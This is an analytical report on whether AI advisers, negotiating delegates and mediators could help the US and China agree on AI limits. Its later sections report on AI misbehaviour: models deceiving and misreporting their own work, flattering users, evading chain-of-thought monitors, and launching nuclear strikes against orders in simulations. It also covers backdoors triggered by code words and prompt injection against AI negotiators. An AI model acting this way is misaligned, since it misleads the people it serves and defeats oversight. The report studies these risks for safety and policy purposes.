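The accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). So a system that persuades well isn't necessarily a good adviser. Suppose an adviser convinces a president that racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. The president can't easily tell whether he changed his mind because the evidence was good or because the adviser made 37 claims in 15 minutes. A system that argued for 3% might have convinced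 him too.

Developers had instructed these systems to persuade, and a system told to give a balanced estimate might behave quite differently. Presidents also have expert staff, though knowledge may offer only a little protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human ones from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single persuasive conversation is therefore unlikely to keep a government committed to a pause that lasts for years.

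### Advisers and delegates in bargaining

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) directly compares advice with delegation. In the experiment, 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and knew only their own values. They took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had planned, and a delegate made moves for the player. Players could decline the help on any turn.

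In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trade. The table compares the new groups with these earlier groups.

| Help available | Change in the group's share of the possible gain | Players who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 percentage points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

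The remaining 21% preferred no help. Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect, and that effect was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. People liked having an adviser, but it made almost no difference to how well they did, which gives some reason to doubt that advice alone will help rivals agree.

In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal produced an average joint gain of 3.2, compared with 2.7 for trades that people proposed on their own. But players often ignored the AI's suggestions or changed them into something more cautious, such as a one-for-one swap. Zhu and colleagues call this a human filter. Haste may partly explain it, because players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took more than ten of them to answer. A government would have days or months to consider a suggestion, but its ministries and legislature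 could each weaken it.

Researchers have tested delegates much more in negotiations between AIs. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model, and conducted about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair.

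Negotiators instructed to be warm reached more deals, so they earned more overall when there were gains from trading concessions. But they got less from each deal than colder negotiators did, while dominant negotiators got more. A government that most feared having no agreement should therefore prefer a warm delegate, while a government that thought its rival was desperate for a deal might choose a dominant one. If both governments chose dominant delegates, they might fail to agree.

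Some tactics that worked in the competition had no human equivalent. One was prompt injection, which means sending a message with text that the other side's AI treats as an instruction. In an arms control negotiation, this would be an attack on the other government's representative, and both sides would need to rule it out before they could rely on AI delegates.

Newer tests are closer to the problems governments face because they involve secrets. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI delegates with private information bargain over supply contracts, and their results are compared with what game theory predicts for fully rational negotiators. This can reveal when a delegate accepts a deal that leaves its own client worse off. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measures how much clients lose when delegates disclose too much, such as the lowest offer the client would accept. Its simulated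 opponents make concessions according to fixed rules, so researchers can calculate how much each disclosure harms the client. But the fixed rules also make these opponents easier to deal with than a foreign ministry trying to trick the delegate.

Delegation might help with the commitment problem. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments on a group game about avoiding a shared risk, in which people handed their decisions to agents before play began. Delegating seemed to work as a commitment, since nobody could change course in anger at what others had done. But gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather have played for themselves. The effect also depends on people being unable to recall their agents, and a government could usually recall its own.

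### Mediation

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It looks for a statement that a group of people with different opinions can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes tests with 5,734 participants. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

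*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each member writes a short opinion. One language model uses these opinions to draft, for example, 32 possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses those rankings to run a simulated election. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

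When Tessler's team removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, more than the drafting did. To see how an election helps, suppose a group of five must choose between statements A, B and C. Two members rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. C has the fewest first choices, but it beats both A and B by three votes to two in head-to-head comparisons, so a good voting rule selects it.

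With two rivals, such an election settles much less. If the United States prefers A and China prefers B, each head-to-head vote among A, B and a compromise ends in a tie. The system could still discard drafts that both sides disliked, but the two governments would have to bargain over the rest.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased, and groups were less divided after the discussion than before it. The AI's lead over human mediators is modest, and its developers consider speed and scale more important. The AI takes seconds, while people take several minutes. That could make mediation affordable for the first time for a citizens' assembly with thousands of members. Two governments that can hire the best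 mediators and talk for a year would gain much less.

Critics mostly accept the results but question the goal. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the scholar Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

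One way to get everyone to endorse a statement is to make it vague. In arms control, a mediator that selects only for endorsement could therefore produce many agreements like the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which is easy to support but very hard to check.

Later trials involve actual disputes, though small ones. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI and human mediators in buyer-seller disputes. The AI suggested trade-offs significantly more often. Sellers got better results with it than with a human mediator when the two sides cared about different things, which is when trade-offs are most valuable. This result has fairly weak statistical support (*p* = 0.04), but it fits the idea that AI could find deals people miss. Sellers' messages also became less emotional after the mediator stepped in.

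*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tests an AI that prepares people separately before they negotiate. The study had only 20 people in the AI group and 18 in the group with human mediators. On a five-point scale, confidence in the outcome rose from 3.3 to 4.1 with the AI and from 3.2 to 3.9 with a human mediator. Neither the AI nor the human mediators made people significantly more ready to see the other side's perspective. This is discouraging for the hope that AI will reduce misperception between rivals, although a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

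Simulated negotiations may overstate how readily people would agree, which is a reason for caution about using them in place of trials with people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of AI agents repeated discussions that groups of people had held about a reasoning puzzle. The AI groups reached full agreement more often than the people had. If the same happened in a simulated treaty negotiation, a government could enter the real talks expecting a deal that its rival would reject.

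A mediator can also influence the result without anyone noticing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI system rewrites the opinions that people exchange, and the direction of its bias affects where the group's opinion settles. Two governments that talked through an AI system would face this risk even if the system never proposed any terms.

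### Simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all of them escalated at first and that most occasionally took violent or even nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. Some launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning didn't make the models safer.

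Few of these studies include people for comparison. One exception is a 2024 wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues about a crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that language models can be more aggressive than national security experts and are significantly affected by changes to the scenario.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed recent simulation. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached various levels on this scale.

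| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more aggressive than it was. The simulation included random accidents that made some actions more severe than the player had chosen, and these accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, whereas Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately.

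More worryingly, no model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When a model took nuclear action, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests could give very different advice in a crisis with an ultimatum.

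The games probably made the models look more aggressive than they would be as advisers. Every game had a winner, and in at least one scenario a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. One of the leaders had a risk-tolerant personality. The models also made the decisions themselves. No people played the same games, so nobody knows whether people would have made more concessions under those rules.

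*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to advice by asking eight American and Chinese models what a government should do in 151 scenarios, varying the country and some of the wording. Each model answered each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of the time. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

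The benchmark also covers arms control. GLM-4.7 advised against cooperation 72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69%, while ERNIE advised cooperation 59% of the time and GPT-5.2 56%. These figures may understate the models' support for agreements, because they could only choose between cooperating and refusing. In a smaller test that also allowed "none of the above", the models chose that option in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as members of a verified coalition do.

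Inconsistency is a bigger problem. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and something milder in others. A president who asked only once wouldn't know that asking again might produce very different advice. This problem, at least, is easy to fix, since staff could ask the question a hundred times and report how often each answer came up.

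Advice also varied with the country receiving it. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this variation may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Two governments might therefore get different answers from the same model about the same crisis because each used its own language.

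### From the laboratory to governments

Some companies already use AI to negotiate. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using an AI platform in 2022 to renegotiate contracts with suppliers, because it had too many suppliers for people to negotiate with each one. A bad contract with one supplier costs Walmart little, and it can learn from thousands of others, but a government negotiating a limit on superintelligence might have only one attempt.

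Governments have started with less ambitious uses of AI, which stay within a single government and so don't require a rival's trust. Payne writes that defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign policy establishments are exploring AI for tasks such as intelligence analysis and contingency planning. Jensen and colleagues say that language models are entering national security work. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI can still influence which options those humans see.

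None of the experiments above combined real rivals, high stakes, secret information and a reason to deceive the AI. That matters because a mediator that works well with honest people could fail with dishonest ones. Participants in the Habermas Machine tests had little to gain by misreporting their opinions about the voting age, whereas a government would have a lot to gain by misleading a mediator about what it wanted.

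In the earlier negotiation example, inspections were worth 8 points to the United States and 2 to China, while chip exports were worth 2 to the United States and 8 to China. Suppose a mediator uses the values each side reports to look for the best deal that gives both sides equal points.

| What the two sides tell the mediator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 8 | 8 |
| China claims to value both issues at 5 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
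| Both claim to value both issues at 5 | 5 | 5 |

China gains half a point by lying, because the mediator compensates it for an apparent sacrifice on inspections. If both sides lie, the mediator can't detect that a trade is possible, so it splits both issues evenly. The two sides then do no better than if they had split the issues evenly without a mediator.

Researchers could test this cheaply by paying people according to their true values and letting them tell the mediator whatever they liked. They could then repeat the experiment with retired diplomats, who would be better at lying, and with teams that had weeks to look for the mediator's weaknesses.

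## Whether rivals could trust the same advice

Governments might lie to an AI system, but the system could also mislead them. Suppose the United States and China are discussing a limit on the size of AI training runs, and an AI adviser tells both that a race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Chinese leaders may suspect that an American company built the adviser to frighten China into stopping. American leaders would suspect the same of a Chinese adviser.

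For the warning to lead to a limit, the adviser has to be accurate, meaning the risk really is about 30%. It also has to be loyal to the person it advises, and not to its developer, a foreign government or some aim of its own. Each government also needs a way to know that its rival's adviser has both qualities, because neither government will hold back if it thinks the other has dismissed the warning.

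An adviser's forecasting record is good evidence of its accuracy but poor evidence of its loyalty. A loyal adviser may be wrong, and a disloyal one might be right about nearly everything so that leaders would believe it on the one occasion when it lied.

### How suspicion weakens a warning

Suppose Chinese leaders think it equally likely that a race is very dangerous or fairly safe. An honest adviser would tell them correctly 90% of the time. One that secretly worked for the United States would always say that racing was dangerous. If the leaders think there is a chance *d* that the adviser is disloyal, a warning should raise their confidence in the danger to

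(0.9 + 0.1*d*)/(1 + *d*).

With no suspicion, this is 90%. If they see a 20% chance of disloyalty, it falls to 77%, and at a 50% chance it falls to 63%, not much higher than where they started.

If the adviser said that racing was fairly safe, though, they could be 90% confident of that no matter how suspicious they were, because an American agent wouldn't say it. Suspicion therefore doesn't weaken advice that goes against the interests of whoever built the system. Carl Shulman made a similar point about American politics in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Republicans may trust Elon Musk's Grok more than other companies' models, so Grok could be especially convincing when it told them something true that they didn't expect to hear. But a clever disloyal adviser could exploit this by conceding minor points to gain trust.

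### Four ways to arrange the advice

The two governments could each use their own adviser, both buy one from the same provider, both examine an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), or build one together.

| | Hidden loyalties | Tampering | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own advisers | Each side can vet its own developers, but not its rival's | Each side guards its own system | Each developer may favour rules that help it |
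| One provider | The provider or its government could influence both sides | The provider could change the model at any time | One company's interests affect both sides |
| Open model | Its developer could hide one that inspectors miss | Each side can keep an identical copy | Training may have built in a bias |
| Joint project | Either side could try to plant one | Each side can watch the other | Small, if governments pay for it |

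Separate advisers are the easiest arrangement to set up, but they reassure rivals the least. If Washington announced that its adviser recommended a training limit, Beijing would have only Washington's word for it.

A government might also be unable to fully trust its own AI adviser. Shulman worries that a contractor could supply the American military with AI systems that would switch their loyalty to the contractor when given a code word. Governments can also make their own advisers unreliable. He imagines a ruling party that uses AI to make its officials as loyal as possible, and later gets leaders who believe its propaganda. An AI adviser built to be equally loyal might be useless for predicting what the United States would do.

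With a single provider, both governments could in principle get the same answer and know that the other had received it too. But the provider could give them different models, and might be able to read both sides' questions. It would also have final control over how the adviser behaved. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should act, is still the only source of instructions at the highest level. That makes sense for a company trying to prevent misuse, but a foreign ministry would want to know whose instructions took priority.

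The provider would also have a financial interest in the answer. Shulman says that if ChatGPT recommended rules for regulating OpenAI that favoured OpenAI, you might doubt the advice. Goldhaber thinks many AI developers have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks. The bias could go either way on a training limit, which would hurt a company about to train a much larger model but could protect one whose existing model was ahead.

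If both sides used an open model, they could run identical copies on their own computers, test them as much as they liked, and keep their questions private. But a model can behave normally until it receives a special input and then turn against its user. Shulman compares searching for such behavior to searching for hidden flaws in Windows. Russian and Chinese security agencies can look for these flaws but can't reliably find every one.

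Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both sides could inspect all the training data and then retrain the model to confirm that they got the same weights. Shulman thought this was too optimistic, because people have managed to hide vulnerabilities in open source software, where anyone can read the code. He agreed that it would help, since a fuller record gives a cheater more chances to slip up.

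An Anthropic experiment in 2025 supports the view that access matters. The company trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are a small sample, and a government trying to hide something would probably take more care than Anthropic did. But a customer of a single provider, like the fourth team, can usually only send the model questions.

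A joint project would let both sides inspect the most. Their experts could choose the data together, watch the training and agree on the adviser's aims before anyone used it. Shulman recommends joint audits of this kind for AI systems that will have police or military power. The leading country would have to share some of its methods, though, unless the partners settled for a system well behind the best. The project would also probably take the longest, and two governments that shared one adviser would have no independent advice to compare with its answers.

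Governments negotiating a training limit would probably do best to keep their own advisers for secret questions, such as how to bargain, and put shared technical questions to an open or jointly built model. Scientists on both sides could then examine the reasoning behind any finding that training runs above a certain size were dangerous.

### What developers have found about honesty and oversight

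All four arrangements would be safer if people could tell whether an AI system was being honest. One way to check is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this promising but imperfect, and warned that changes in how developers build models might make it less useful.

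In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The finding in the title is reassuring because a model that can't control what it writes in its chain of thought will find it hard to hide anything there. But by September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra had reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

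OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Ordinary customers might be happy with a model that is better behaved but harder to check. A rival government would have less reason to be, because it would have to take the company's word with weaker means of confirming it.

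Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited such reasoning and that news coverage had caused undue alarm. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. One reason is that better models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

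Developers may be able to slow or reverse this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. This training made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models that they had deliberately made harder to monitor. It is unclear whether it would work as well on the largest models.

Models can also give misleading accounts of their own work. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6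 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. An adviser that did this might report that it had checked a treaty for loopholes without mentioning an annex it couldn't open.

Flattery is a subtler problem, because leaders could mistake it for loyalty. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Forethought still considers it an unsolved problem to make an AI system serve a person's real interests rather than tell them what they want to hear.

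If advisers on both sides flattered their governments, they could prevent a deal by creating the overconfidence that advice is supposed to correct. In the earlier example of two states that dispute $100, each had an even chance of winning a war that would cost it $20. If each state's adviser told its leaders their chances were 75%, each state would value war at $55, and no division of the $100 could satisfy both.

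Hidden reasons are harder to detect than flattery. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an older Anthropic study in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since shown that a hint can shape the written reasoning without being mentioned, so leaving it out isn't necessarily dishonest. For some models, other measures classed as faithful more than half of the explanations that had been judged unfaithful.

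Governments could test an adviser before trusting it, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and that a model may act differently if it recognises a test. Exame reports that in one test, six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 84% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 24% in real coding work. Test results are still useful, since OpenAI found that models with better scores also tended to behave better in real use. But no test could fully reproduce a crisis in which the adviser's answer might decide whether two nuclear powers go to war.

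Outside experts are starting to examine some of this. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that four organisations would study its models and safeguards from within. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but says their access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI can ask the organisations to remove confidential information from their reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable.

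These assessments could eventually help rivals too, but they mainly test whether a model works against OpenAI's intentions. A model that spied on a foreign government because OpenAI wanted it to would not be doing that, so a Chinese customer would also need someone to test for such spying.

### When two advisers agree

Even two honest and loyal advisers can make the same mistake. Suppose an American adviser and a Chinese one are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, so their agreement is strong evidence. But if they learned from similar data, they may make the same errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

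| How often the second adviser in effect repeats the first | Chance that both are wrong | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 1.2% |
| Half the time | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 80% of the time | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

This is correlated error, a particular worry for the United States and China. Labs in both countries first train their models on much the same internet text, and Chinese labs also train on the outputs of American models. If an American model had a blind spot about the dangers of AI, a Chinese model might have picked it up. The two governments could then be reassured that their separate advisers agreed, even though the agreement came from a shared error.

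The UK's AI Security Institute warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In a simulation, it used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, the newer model missed 19% of the cases when it saw only a record of the older model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. It isn't clear how much, if any, of the failure came from shared blind spots without the same test on a monitor from another company. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

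Rivals could measure how often their advisers make mistakes on the same questions by giving both thousands of questions with known answers. If each was wrong on 10% and both were wrong on about 1%, their errors would look independent. If both were wrong on 6%, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right. Governments could then train one adviser on different data or with different methods. They would still have to assume that advisers that err independently on ordinary questions also do so on questions about superintelligence.

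### How each side could check an adviser

Checking an adviser is hardest for a country that is behind in AI and has to judge a system it couldn't have built. Shulman suggests involving people whom each side already trusts. For example, Chinese scientists could help build or audit an adviser that China was expected to believe. He also suggests that researchers could find the part of the model's network that represents what is true and read the answer from there. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, isn't yet reliable enough for this.

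Shulman also proposes rules that make lying difficult, modelled on reforms in science. He says that only around half of the studies in prestigious journals may hold up when other researchers repeat them. Studies hold up much more often when a journal accepts them before the results are known, because the researchers can't adjust their analysis to get a publishable answer. Similar rules could require AI advisers to state in advance what evidence would change their conclusions, and to give consistent answers when the countries' names are swapped.

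To test such rules, researchers would train a strong model to lie while obeying them and see whether it could fool a weaker judge. They would improve the rules until the judge rejected the lies but still accepted true answers. The rules should be few and simple, so that nobody can write the answers they want into them. Shulman mentions an early experiment of this kind by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide flaws in code. The researchers' procedures caught some but not all of the flaws.

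Such rules would also help a weaker country check claims made by the leading country's adviser. If the American adviser claimed that a certain training method produced deceptive models, China's own system could ask for an experiment small enough for Chinese researchers to repeat. China could then judge the claim by its own results, without needing the American model's weights. But the British test suggests that giving a checker more explanation can make it less likely to notice a violation, although Exame also cites studies in which reading the reasoning helped.

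Shulman suggests weakening hidden triggers with extra training, or having several systems vote so that no single one controls the answer. A vote helps only if the systems don't share the same trigger or blind spot. He also points out that governments have strong reasons to pay for this research, because they need to know that the AI systems in their own armies are loyal. Some of the necessary tools might therefore be developed even if no rivals were planning an agreement.

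### Whether good advisers would arrive in time

AI advice may become accurate almost automatically as the technology improves. Shulman notes that a system that writes software must already predict whether its programs will work, so companies have commercial reasons to improve its judgement. They have much less reason to make it trustworthy to a foreign government. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today.

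An adviser good enough to judge the dangers of superintelligence might also be good enough to help build it. According to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and in some tests it is better than GPT-6 Astra at avoiding chain-of-thought monitoring. If the advances that make advisers more useful also make them harder to check and speed up the race, governments may not get advice worth trusting until the race is nearly over.

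In Gan's model, the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists lasts 18 months at full speed. If governments waited until it began and then spent a year testing an adviser, they would have six months left to negotiate a limit and set up inspections. If the tests took 18 months, they would have no time left. Forecasts about next year's politics also take a year to score, and by then newer models will have replaced the one that made them. Leaders would have to trust either an old model with a good record or a new one with little record.

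Forethought suggests starting early with low-stakes uses, since people need time to build confidence even in a truly neutral system. The two governments could, for instance, agree now on how to test an adviser and try the procedure on today's models. That would save months later, though they would have to repeat many of the tests on each new model.

Rivals also wouldn't need to trust an adviser for everything. If it found a loophole in a draft treaty, lawyers on both sides could check the clause themselves. Today's systems could already help in this way. The delay matters most for questions that people can't check, such as the size of the risk from a system that doesn't yet exist.

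### The same tools in the wrong hands

Trustworthy coordination tools would also help people who shouldn't coordinate. Forethought warns that AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society, and that a small group could use them to plot a coup. It also worries that ordinary selfishness and crime could increase if automated systems replace the social ties that encourage people to behave well.

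Conspirators, much like rival states, may each be willing to act only if the others do, and each fears betrayal. A confidential system that could find willing partners and confirm that they were keeping their promises would help conspirators as well as states. Companies could use the same monitoring system to keep a safety agreement or to fix prices. Forethought sees no easy way to settle how private these tools should be, because too much openness would allow surveillance and complete secrecy would protect criminals.

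Forethought still thinks people should build some of these tools. The benefits could be very large, and it considers some of the tools close to necessary for getting through the development of advanced AI safely. It also expects somebody to build them anyway, so careful developers who start early could influence which versions spread and who has access. The public could also use the tools to organise against a cartel or a coup. Small groups with clear shared interests already work together fairly easily, so widely available tools might help large groups more.

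The claim that somebody will build a technology anyway is also a common excuse for racing, and it can't justify building every version. It is most convincing for the tools that Forethought considers hardest to misuse, such as mediation that everyone can see and treaty-drafting software that everyone can use. A US–China limit on training would benefit from both, but it would probably also need confidential monitoring, which is much easier to abuse. The two governments could reduce that danger by publishing the questions the monitor may answer, so that their legislatures and other countries could at least see what was being checked.
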